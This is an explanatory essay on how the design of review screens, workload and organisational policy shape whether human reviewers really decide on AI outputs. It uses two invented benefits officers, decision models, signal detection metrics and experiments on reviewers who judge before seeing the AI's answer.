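# How interface design affects whether people really decide on AI outputs

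## What it means for a reviewer to decide

Human oversight of AI means having a person review an AI system's output. Benefits agencies, hospitals, banks and recruiters use software that produces a score, a recommendation or a proposed action. An employee, the reviewer, then confirms, changes or rejects it, either before or after it takes effect. Employers and legislators rely on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and European data protection law treats a decision differently when a person had a real part in it.

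Reviewers usually see a case on a screen whose designer has already decided which facts appear and in what order, what the reviewer can do about them, and how much work each response takes. A reviewer may therefore have full formal authority to disagree with the AI but little chance to use it.

### Two officers under one rule

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses software to flag claims for possible fraud, and its staff handbook lets every officer reject any flag. The software flags one claim because the claimant's rent seems to have risen tenfold in a month, but a clerk had left out a decimal point. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text for organisations that use algorithms, describes a similar error, in which a misplaced comma produces a suspiciously high amount that a person would quickly recognise as a typo.

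Officer A opens the case and sees a red banner with the words "high risk". A "confirm" button below it is preselected, so pressing Enter upholds the flag. To disagree, she must open a second page and write an essay of at least 300 words. She has to click a link to see the claimant's file. The next case loads as soon as she confirms.

Officer B opens the same case and sees the file first, with the rent for each of the past twelve months. He records a view: suspicious, not suspicious or unsure. The score appears only after he has done this, along with the factors that raised it, starting with the rent entry. He can uphold the flag, reject it, correct the entry or write to the claimant for more information. He gives one line of reasons for his choice, and the next case doesn't appear until he opens it.

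Both officers have the same *formal authority*, meaning that rules or job descriptions allow them to depart from the AI output. They differ in *practical discretion*, the real ability to reach a different decision and carry it out, given the screen, the time and information available, and the consequences. Officer A could still find the typing error in the decimal point, but she would have to suspect it despite the red banner, look for the file, and then write 300 words about the error.

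### Authority on paper and in practice

The distinction is older than AI-assisted review. Two economists, Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and built a model of how the two come apart. A superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. The subordinate learns what each project is worth with probability e, the superior with probability E, and both pay for the effort. An informed superior picks her own favourite and overrules the subordinate where they differ. An uninformed superior approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since some of the projects are very bad and a blind pick of her own might land on one. Her expected payoff is

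u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

where B is the profit from her favourite project, α (above 0 and at most 1) is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g_P(E) is the cost of her investigation. The middle term is the rubber stamp. To put in some illustrative numbers: if e is 0.9 and E is 0.6, the subordinate's proposal goes through on trust 36 per cent of the time. If overwork pushes E down to 0.1, the figure is 81 per cent. Her right to overrule him has not changed at all.

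Officer A fits the superior's role and the fraud software fits the subordinate's well, though not perfectly. Software has no career to advance, so α has to stand for something closer to accuracy. As in the model, a reviewer who knows nothing about the case but knows that the software is usually right acts sensibly when she confirms its output, so confirming need not mean that she is lazy or gullible. The screen matters because it changes g_P, the effort of finding out. Officer A has to fetch the rent history, which Officer B already has in front of him. The screen also changes the effort of overruling, which the basic model leaves out. The informed superior in Aghion and Tirole can overrule without further effort, but Officer A still has to write the essay after she finds the error.

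Scholars of public administration make a similar distinction. In *Dimensions of Discretion*, Hupe (2013) compared how several disciplines treat the freedom of front-line officials such as police officers, teachers and welfare staff. He found that "discretion" refers both to the freedom that a rule maker grants and to the way officials use it. He quotes K. C. Davis's *Discretionary Justice* (1969), which defines discretion by the "effective limits" on an official's power. An essay requirement is an effective limit even if no rule book mentions it. Several writers in Hupe's survey, however, describe officials who have more freedom in practice than on paper because their superiors cannot watch them closely. Officer A has less freedom in practice than on paper, and software can log her every click.

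Regulators have recently addressed the same gap. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, lists common false assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and that they have workable means to override the system. The Dutch Data Protection Authority published guidelines in July 2025 after a consultation, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The authority gives the example of a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system.

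Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Interface design most directly affects power and knowledge. Self-control and good intentions depend more on the person and the employer, although a tedious interface can wear down anyone's self-control by the end of a shift.

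### Five features of a review screen

The two officers' screens differ in the information shown, its order, the options offered, the effort each option takes, and the pace.

Officer A's banner gives her a conclusion but no reasons for it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that a red score can imply fraud where there is none, and a bare figure such as a risk score of 0.5 means little to a reviewer who does not know what went into it or how other cases scored. More data does not necessarily help, since an algorithm may draw on thousands of data points, too many for a reviewer to take in. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) proposes a usable standard. The reviewer should see, or easily retrieve, whatever helps in deciding whether to intervene, how, and with what effect. For hiring software, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) calls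 for access to the source evidence, a defined verification task, and the authority to act on discrepancies. Officer B has source evidence in the rent history. The list of factors behind the score also helps him, but it describes how the software calculated the score, and he could not have checked the rent from it alone.

Order matters because of *anchoring*, in which the first piece of information people see influences their later judgement, whatever that information happens to be. If Officer A does open the file, she reads it as the file of a high-risk claimant. Anchoring can also happen without a score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority points out that when a list is sorted alphabetically by town, somebody in Amsterdam may be investigated more than somebody in Zoetermeer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment that compared AI support with and without recommendations, describes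 recommendations as a "moving anchor" that shifted people's strategy without improving their ability to tell correct from incorrect.

Officer A can only confirm or reject, while Officer B can also correct the entry or write to the claimant, as a sensible official would do about a puzzling rent figure. A yes/no choice may replace a tailored solution that the same official could have reached before the software was introduced. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, goes further and denies that a set of options is ever a "neutral menu", because somebody has already turned need into a predicted cost or risk into a probability before anybody chooses. Still, fewer buttons can sometimes help. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with grading experience to design a screen for overseeing an AI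 grader. Two of the four groups left out the accept/reject choice for each individual test to stop themselves from slipping back into grading everything by hand.

Officer A's screen is most lopsided in the effort it requires, since she can agree with a keystroke but must write an essay to disagree. Employers have good reason to want explanations. A written reason can expose a careless rejection or help engineers fix the software, and the EDPS accepts that operators may have to explain why they rejected an output. But the same argument applies to careless confirmations, and Officer B's screen meets it with far less effort by asking for one line either way. Requiring an essay also makes it especially hard to act on knowledge that is difficult to articulate. The Dutch Data Protection Authority imagines an interviewer who senses that a candidate lacks leadership qualities but begins to doubt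 this on seeing that an algorithm has given the candidate a 9. The interviewer's impression may be sound, but it is hard to put into words, while the algorithm's score is already explicit.

Pace covers both the time spent on each case and the rhythm in which cases arrive. Officer A's queue moves on as soon as she confirms, so an hour of quick confirmations feels like good work. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says that review loses its function once it becomes routine and no longer influences the outcome. It suggests breaking the rhythm with control questions, changes in how results appear, or occasional cases that the reviewer must decide without the algorithm. It also cautions that presenting results differently may change the decision itself, and that two claimants with the same facts should get the same treatment.

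### Causes outside the screen

A reviewer with an excellent interface may still confirm every AI output, because workload, poor training, a strict hierarchy and fear of blame also reduce practical discretion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight an organisational design problem first and an interface problem second. Among other things, it recommends that overriding an output not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput.

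That ranking is hard to defend in general, because each kind of cause changes the effect of the other. Suppose Officer A's essay takes ten minutes. If she must clear 60 cases in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, so the essay for a single disagreement takes longer than she has for a whole case. With 15 cases a day, she has 32 minutes for each, and the essay is only a nuisance. The influence also runs the other way. Officer B's first view is recorded to help him think, but if his manager searches the records for officers who disagreed with the software, he will soon learn to write "suspicious" whatever he thinks.

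Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Client advisers had the authority to override it. The EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene, and that the form of the results made it difficult to judge whether they suited the individual. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, which reduced even the advisers' formal authority. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, staff learned from a handbook that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer's warning not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". The advisers' reluctance seems to have come from both the software's change log and a fear of blame that was not part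 of the software, but it is impossible to tell from this case how much each contributed.

Internal policies seem to have mattered more than interface design in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised automated debts against welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. The EDPS attributes the lack of proper review to policies and targets that favoured the number of debt notices over their accuracy. Staff had the understanding to override the system and, in theory, the power, so a clearer screen would probably have changed little.

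### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

When Officer A presses Enter on a wrong flag, we cannot tell why from the keystroke alone. She may have shown *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output in place of one's own search and judgement. The Dutch Data Protection Authority describes it as people overestimating how accurate algorithms are. But she may just as well think poorly of the software and confirm because the essay is too long, or because, as the EDPS suggests of some operators, she fears the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Training about automation bias would not help her then, though a shorter form or a different manager might.

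The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, where people reject algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, it often arises when algorithms make decisions about people, such as who gets a visa or a loan. Officer B could show it too, because he wrote "not suspicious" before he saw the score and could anchor on that answer despite good evidence against it.

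An *override* is a reviewer's decision to reject or change an AI output. A high number of overrides does not show that a reviewer is exercising independent judgment, because random rejections count the same as correct ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software flags 100 claims and that 80 of the flags are right. An officer who confirms every flag leaves 20 errors. An officer who rejects 20 flags at random will, on average, reject 4 wrong ones and 16 right ones. That leaves 16 honest claimants under suspicion and 16 frauds unpursued, for a total of 32 errors, which is worse than having no review. An officer who rejects only the 20 wrong flags leaves no errors, but has the same override count as the officer who rejects at random.

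The aim is for reviewers to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Faas and colleagues define effective oversight similarly, as detecting inadequate outputs and intervening appropriately. The Dutch Data Protection Authority considers the frequency of overrides a starting point for further investigation. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists both override frequency and error detection rate as things to track. Measuring the error detection rate requires cases where the right answer is already known. The checklist also treats a constant need for intervention as a fault in the system that the organisation should fix before the system is used.

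The two kinds of error are also not equally serious. A wrongly upheld flag may cost a family its rent money, while a wrongly rejected one costs the agency money it might recover later. The EDPS notes that an employer may tell operators to watch more closely for false alarms or for misses, depending on how each affects people. An agency has to decide how much weight to give each error before it can judge whether its officers override flags too often or too rarely.

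## How a screen can steer a decision, and how to measure it

Several features of Officer A's screen push her towards agreement. The red banner affects what she believes about the claim. The essay requirement affects what she does about that belief, without changing the belief itself. Other features wear down her attention or weaken her sense that the decision is hers. These effects show up differently in an agency's records, and some of the most common measures don't detect them at all.

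### An early output as an anchor

A score is evidence, so it should influence a reviewer to some extent. Suppose Officer A, from the file alone, would put the chance of fraud at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the software is four times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as an honest one. If it flags this claim, she should multiply her odds by four, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence. The odds are then even, which is a 50 per cent chance of fraud. Whether she sees the file or the flag first should make no difference.

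Anchoring can lead her to count the flag twice. After seeing it, she may read the unusual rent entry as concealment rather than a typing error and decide that the file alone supports even odds. She then multiplies those odds by four for the flag and arrives at 80 per cent. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen to physicians. The physician starts from the AI output, looks for signs that confirm it, and never does the thinking that might have exposed an error.

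The usual remedy is *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes the reviewer think first, for instance by recording a judgement before seeing the AI output. The output should then revise an existing view instead of shaping a new one. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, object that the reviewer may be anchored to her own first answer. She also still receives a finished conclusion from an analysis she took no part in, and has to work backwards to a justification. They are more hopeful about software that lays out evidence for and against several hypotheses and recommends none of them. Their paper is conceptual and tests neither design. In a study by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians did no better overall when they had to answer first.

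### The price of disagreeing

Unequal effort can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong. Let G be what she gains by correcting a wrong output, L what she loses by rejecting a right one, and k the extra effort of rejecting over confirming. Rejecting is worth her while when

p·G − (1 − p)·L > k, which is the same as p > (L + k) / (G + L)

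If G and L are both 10 and k is zero, she rejects any output that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If having to write an essay raises k to 8, she rejects an output only when she is more than 90 per cent sure it is wrong, so she will confirm one that she is 80 per cent sure is wrong. If k is larger than G, she will confirm even an output she is certain is wrong. Fear of blame raises L. If L is 30 and she has no essay to write, she needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that an output is wrong before she rejects it.

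G includes only what matters to the officer. A claimant's lost rent counts only as far as she cares about it or her employer rewards her for preventing it. People rarely do this arithmetic. Asking the officer confidentially what she really thought would show whether she believed a wrong flag or accepted it because rejecting it wasn't worth the trouble.

### Missing options

When a screen offers only yes or no, both answers can be wrong. The right response to the mistyped rent is to correct the entry and run the claim again. Upholding the flag puts an honest claimant under suspicion, while rejecting it clears the claimant but leaves the error in the file, where it may trigger another flag next month. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of a civil servant who used to assess a family's finances by talking to them at home and now has only an online form. It considers a decision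 generally more automated the more the person has to adapt to the algorithm.

Removing options can also prevent mistakes. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Six possible actions appeared each time, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe. Accuracy was detectably higher than with all six options only in the group with a single action, where participants had no other action to choose.

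Participants could always reject everything, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this was because rejecting could not rescue the drone, which made it a "pseudo-choice". A benefits officer who can reject a flag but cannot act on the underlying claim is in a similar position. The drone study does not show how often people would resist a bad recommendation, because the simulated AI left the correct action available in every round but the last, when every action led to a crash.

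### Repetition

Wrong outputs are harder to catch when they are rare, partly because checking so seldom finds one. If 1 output in 20 is wrong, an officer has a 36 per cent chance of reviewing 20 in a row without meeting an error. If 1 in 100 is wrong, she has a 37 per cent chance of reviewing 100 without meeting one. After each check that finds no error, she has a little more reason to skip the next. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that follows many similar requests for approval. It creates a problem for designers because improving the software gives reviewers less practice at finding its faults.

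Training has only a limited effect. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus's and Boeing's design philosophies and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests adding some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select to the list for review. An officer who knows this cannot assume that everyone on the list deserves suspicion. The EDPS considers a decision equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, so a process in which a person habitually confirms outputs can count as automated.

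### Feeling less responsible

A reviewer may also object less because the decision no longer feels like her own. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) develops this idea for weapons and medical software. Its first example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard. The investigation found nothing wrong with the ship's software or hardware. The controllers believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing away. Their display did not show its rate of climb or descent, so they had to compare readings from different times and work it out "in their heads, on scratch pads, or on a calculator" during combat.

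Officer A's hidden file is a much milder version of the same obstacle. The controllers could have worked out the decisive fact from data they already had, but only with effort they could hardly spare.

Cummings argues that an interface can cause a deeper problem than poor usability by acting as a "moral buffer", which distances people psychologically from the consequences of their actions. She cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the other person, but only 35 per cent did when they could not. She adds that people tend to treat computers as agents. Pilots ask of their flight software, "What is it doing?", and in one interview study computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. She also discusses APACHE,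 a hospital tool that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it for consultation only, but she fears that overworked staff could come to treat its advice as the default and feel that the computer had made the decision to end life support.

The Vincennes case does not really support this part of her argument, because the poor display is enough to explain the mistake. Milgram's experiments varied the distance to a victim and involved no computer advice, so the drone experiment is a more direct test. After the final crash, participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six. The other three groups did not differ, so felt responsibility fell only when the screen removed practically all choice. However, the study measured how people felt after the crash, and those who felt less responsible then were not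 necessarily less careful before it. Outsiders may also still hold the operator responsible. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which human operators take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

Making people answer for their decisions seems to help. Cummings reports an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people flying a simulator had to justify their strategies and results. They missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to report, and followed its wrong advice less often. This supports asking for reasons, but Officer A has to give them only when she disagrees, so she can confirm without having to answer for it.

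Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because responsibility is diluted in groups. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, by contrast, recommends a team of reviewers who share the mental load, so that nobody has to carry a decision alone. Both concerns are reasonable. A team could divide the expertise among its members and still name one of them to decide.

### Approval and veto

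How much a reviewer's inattention matters depends on what happens when she does nothing. Engineers have long classified systems by how much they leave to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-level scale that dates back to 1970s research on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Up to level 6, the table closely follows the plain wording in SKYbrary, an aviation safety library.

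| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Suggests many ways to do the task |
| 3 | Ranks or narrows down the alternatives |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
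| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

Levels 5 and 6 can look almost the same on a screen, with one recommendation and a button or two, but they differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose an officer has 1,000 outputs to review, 50 of them wrong, and runs out of time for 200. Under level 5, those 200 outputs wait. About 190 of them are right, so the harm is mostly delay. Under level 6, all 200 take effect, including about 10 wrong ones that nobody has looked at. A veto makes sense where delay is the greater danger, as in emergency braking, but it is a poor fit for fraud flags.

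A veto is also of little use if the time limit is too short. Cummings describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the war in Iraq, killing three people. The operators were at level 6 on the scale, with formal authority to stop each launch, but they had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they lacked training on a very complex system.

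Officer A works at level 5 because no flag takes effect until she presses Enter, though her preselected button brings her close to level 6. Officer B's software also waits for his approval. The level therefore cannot explain why the two officers have such different practical discretion.

Parasuraman and colleagues refined the scale by applying it separately to four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Holmberg and colleagues use these stages to explain how a recommendation changes a person's job. An officer whose software only gathers a claimant's records still has to analyse them, but if the software also analyses them and picks an answer, her job becomes supervising the software's analysis, often without anyone having intended it. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the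 framework is much use for design and question whether it predicts how people perform in complex workplaces. It is probably safest to use the levels to describe who has to act, and to measure separately how well people do it.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose that Officer B and a colleague, Officer C, each review the same 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Officer B catches 40 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 20 right ones. Officer C rejects 60 at random, on average 3 wrong and 57 right. Both have rejected 60 outputs, so both have agreed with the AI 94 per cent of the time. If every mistaken rejection leads to a wrong decision, Officer B ends with 30 wrong decisions and Officer C with 104, compared with 50 if they had accepted every output.

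Signal detection theory offers a better description. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever looks worse than some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d', is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, measured by how far apart the two groups are. The *criterion*, c, is how reluctant the reviewer is to object, measured by where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between the groups, with positive values meaning more reluctance.

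Both follow from the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that she rejects.

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. Officer B's hit rate is 40/50, or 0.80. His false-alarm rate is 20/950, or about 0.021, and z(0.021) is −2.03. His d' is therefore 0.84 + 2.03 = 2.87, and his c is −½ (0.84 − 2.03) = 0.60. Officer C's hit and false-alarm rates are both 0.06, and z(0.06) is −1.55, so her d' is zero and her c is 1.55.

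| | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 94% | 94% |
| Wrong outputs caught, of 50 | 40 | 3 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 950 | 20 | 57 |
| Wrong final decisions | 30 | 104 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.9 | 0 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Some reluctance to object is sensible when wrong outputs are rare. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong outputs, divided by d'. For Officer B that is ln(19)/2.87, or about 1.0. His actual criterion is 0.6, so he objects more readily than he would if he only wanted to minimise the number of errors. A criterion of 0.6 would be ideal if letting a wrong output through were about 3.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

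Now suppose the agency applies the essay requirement to Officer B. He can tell right outputs from wrong ones as well as before (d' is still about 2.9), but he is more reluctant to reject outputs (c has risen to about 1.2). He catches only 30 wrong outputs and mistakenly rejects 4 right ones. His wrong decisions fall from 30 to 24, but 20 wrong outputs now get through instead of 10. If each of those does three times the harm of a mistaken rejection, total harm rises from 50 units to 64. A manager who saw only the fall in wrong decisions and the rise in agreement, to 96.6 per cent, might think the form had helped.

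*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present among 16 words, some with simulated AI help that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, but those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Compared with people who had no AI, their c was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those without AI. A hit in this task meant finding a real theme, so c measured how readily people said a theme was present, not how readily they overruled the AI. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but showed the same shift in criterion, which suggests that professionals may be susceptible too,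 though the people tested were lay volunteers.

The formulas can mislead when an officer confirms every output. Her hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, and z is infinite at zero. A common fix adds half a case to each count of rejections and one case to each total. With 50 wrong outputs and 950 right ones, this gives her a d' of about 0.9, although she has detected no errors. Reports should always show the raw counts beside the score.

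### Planted errors, review time and first judgements

To calculate a hit rate, an agency has to know which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work it often never finds out. It can instead use a *planted error*, a case with a known wrong AI output, inserted to test whether reviewers catch it. The agency prepares a realistic case with a wrong flag, places it in the ordinary queue, records what the officer does, and withdraws the case before the flag affects anyone. The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls this "mystery shopping" and suggests repeating it regularly. Researchers have also used the method on programmers who approve the actions of coding agents.

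Planted errors alone measure only hits. An officer who rejects everything would score 100 per cent, so the test also needs cases in which the AI is known to be right. Tests also tend to include few planted errors, which makes the results imprecise. An officer who catches 16 of 20 has a hit rate of 80 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. Planting many more errors may make officers more watchful than usual. If an agency plants 50 errors among 1,000 outputs that already contain 50, it nearly doubles the error rate. The choice of errors matters too, because a misplaced decimal point is easier to invent and spot than a subtle bias against one group of claimants, which no single planted case will reveal. The Dutch authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, so an agency should explain what it will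 do with the results.

Review time is much easier to collect, since most software logs it already. It is most useful for showing that a file was not read. If a file takes two minutes to read and an officer confirms the flag after four seconds, she did not read it. A long review proves less, because she may have been doing something else. In the word-theme experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, against 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation, but were not detectably more accurate overall. Averages can also hide large differences between reviews. An officer who spends 5 seconds on each of 90 cases and three minutes on each of 10 averages 22.5 seconds, although none of her reviews was close to that length. She may be saving her effort for the difficult cases, or she may be confirming nine flags in ten unread. In *Challenges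 of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list time to resolution and effectiveness among the possible measures of an intervention.

Officer B records his own view before the score appears, so the agency can see how often he changes his mind and in which direction. Only the cases where his first view differs from the AI output can show its influence. If he switches to the AI's answer in half of these, he may be learning from good advice or abandoning sound judgements, and the agency again needs known answers to tell which. It cannot measure the AI's influence on Officer A this way, because she sees the score first and has no earlier judgement to compare. Asking her for one would change the screen that the agency wanted to study. Some officers will also enter a careless first view if they know that the software is about to give them an answer,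 which makes the AI look more helpful than it is.

None of these measures can show that a case needed an outcome the screen does not offer. If the only choices are to uphold or reject, an officer can score perfectly on planted errors while every claimant who needed a corrected entry or a phone call gets neither. An agency would have to look for such cases in complaints and appeals, or ask its officers what they would have done if the screen had not limited their choices.

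### Two standards of success

Even a good d' does not show whether the review was worth having. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person would alone.

An officer can meet one standard and fail the other. In the 1,000-case example, the AI alone is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose that officers working without it are right 90 per cent of the time. Officer B, at 97 per cent, meets both standards, and Officer C, at 89.6 per cent, meets neither. An officer who confirms everything scores 95 per cent, which is better than an unaided officer, although she has contributed nothing. If the AI is instead right 60 per cent of the time, an unaided officer 85 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent, the officer has improved on the AI's result but done worse than she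 would have without it. In an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians using an AI did worse than the AI alone while it was reliable, and worse than unaided physicians once it was not.

An agency deciding whether review adds accuracy should compare the decisions officers make using the AI with those of the AI alone. If it is deciding whether to introduce the software, it should compare them with the decisions of unaided officers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting and overriding its errors, and achieving "synergy" with it, in which the pair outperforms both the person and the AI. The paper judges effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the percentage of correct decisions is not a sufficient measure.

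Both comparisons need data that an agency will have only if it plans ahead. It must record what the AI would have decided without review, and have officers decide some cases without the AI. The second baseline can also deteriorate because, as Schlicker and colleagues note, handing tasks to AI may erode people's own skills. If officers get worse at assessing claims alone after years of relying on the software, "no worse than the unaided person" becomes an easier standard to meet, so an agency would do well to measure their unaided performance before introducing the software.

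## Experiments on whether the reviewer sees the case or the AI's answer first

Officer B's screen is based on the idea that a reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI output stays independent of it. But the agency acts on his final decision, which he makes after seeing the score. Researchers have compared the two orders with crowdworkers, vets, physicians and trainee teachers, and the results are mixed.

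### Early results in favour of judging first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where it includes checklists and deliberate pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. In their online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate so they could replace it. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75 per cent of the time. On some screens, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. On others, participants saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

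When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time if its suggestion appeared at once, and 27 per cent of the time with one of the three forcing designs. People with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Over all the meals, forcing made no detectable difference (57 per cent with it, 56 per cent when the suggestion appeared at once). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on the meals where the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three designs, so their experiment supports making people stop and think but provides little evidence about answering first in particular.

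Professionals showed a similar trade-off. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's estimates beside the X-ray from the start, and the other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. On findings where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, those who diagnosed first did slightly worse when the AI was right (94 per cent accuracy against 96) and slightly better when it was wrong (66 against 62). Over all findings the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 90 and 91 per cent, while the AI alone scored 94.

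The radiologists who judged first barely used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, about 5 per cent of those the AI contradicted, and they rated its advice as less useful than the other group did. They were independent of the AI mostly because they ignored it. The AI's influence on the other group also seems to have depended on whether the finding was critical. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, 76 per cent of the radiologists' diagnoses agreed with it if they had seen the flag from the start, against 65 per cent if they had judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results, so it needs repeating.

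### When it pays to keep a first answer

Some arithmetic shows why sticking to a first answer can help in one setting and hurt in another. Suppose a reviewer has two options, such as "normal" and "abnormal". Let h be the share of her first answers that are right, a the share of the AI's answers that are right, and s the chance that she switches to the AI's answer when the two disagree. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, so that s is the same for both, then

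final accuracy = h + s·(a − h)

When there are only two options and the reviewer and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Switching to the AI's answer corrects an error if the AI is right and introduces one if the reviewer is right, so switching in every disagreement would change her accuracy by a − h, the AI's accuracy minus her own. Suppose that 80 per cent of her first answers are right and she switches in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. She ends at 87.5 per cent if the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and at 65 per cent if it is right 50 per cent of the time. A reviewer who never switches stays at 80 per cent in both cases.

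If judging first only makes people switch to the AI's answer less often, it protects them from a bad AI but also loses them some of the benefit of a good one. The dog X-ray results fit this pattern. The AI was about four points more accurate than the radiologists' provisional diagnoses, but the radiologists switched in only 5 per cent of disagreements, which by the formula would gain them 0.2 points. A reviewer gains more than the formula predicts only if she switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong, and designers hope that answering first will help her do this.

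### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker and colleagues created a situation in which sticking to a first answer would have helped. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that the researchers described as 96 per cent accurate. In fact, the researchers had set the recommendations themselves, making them right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

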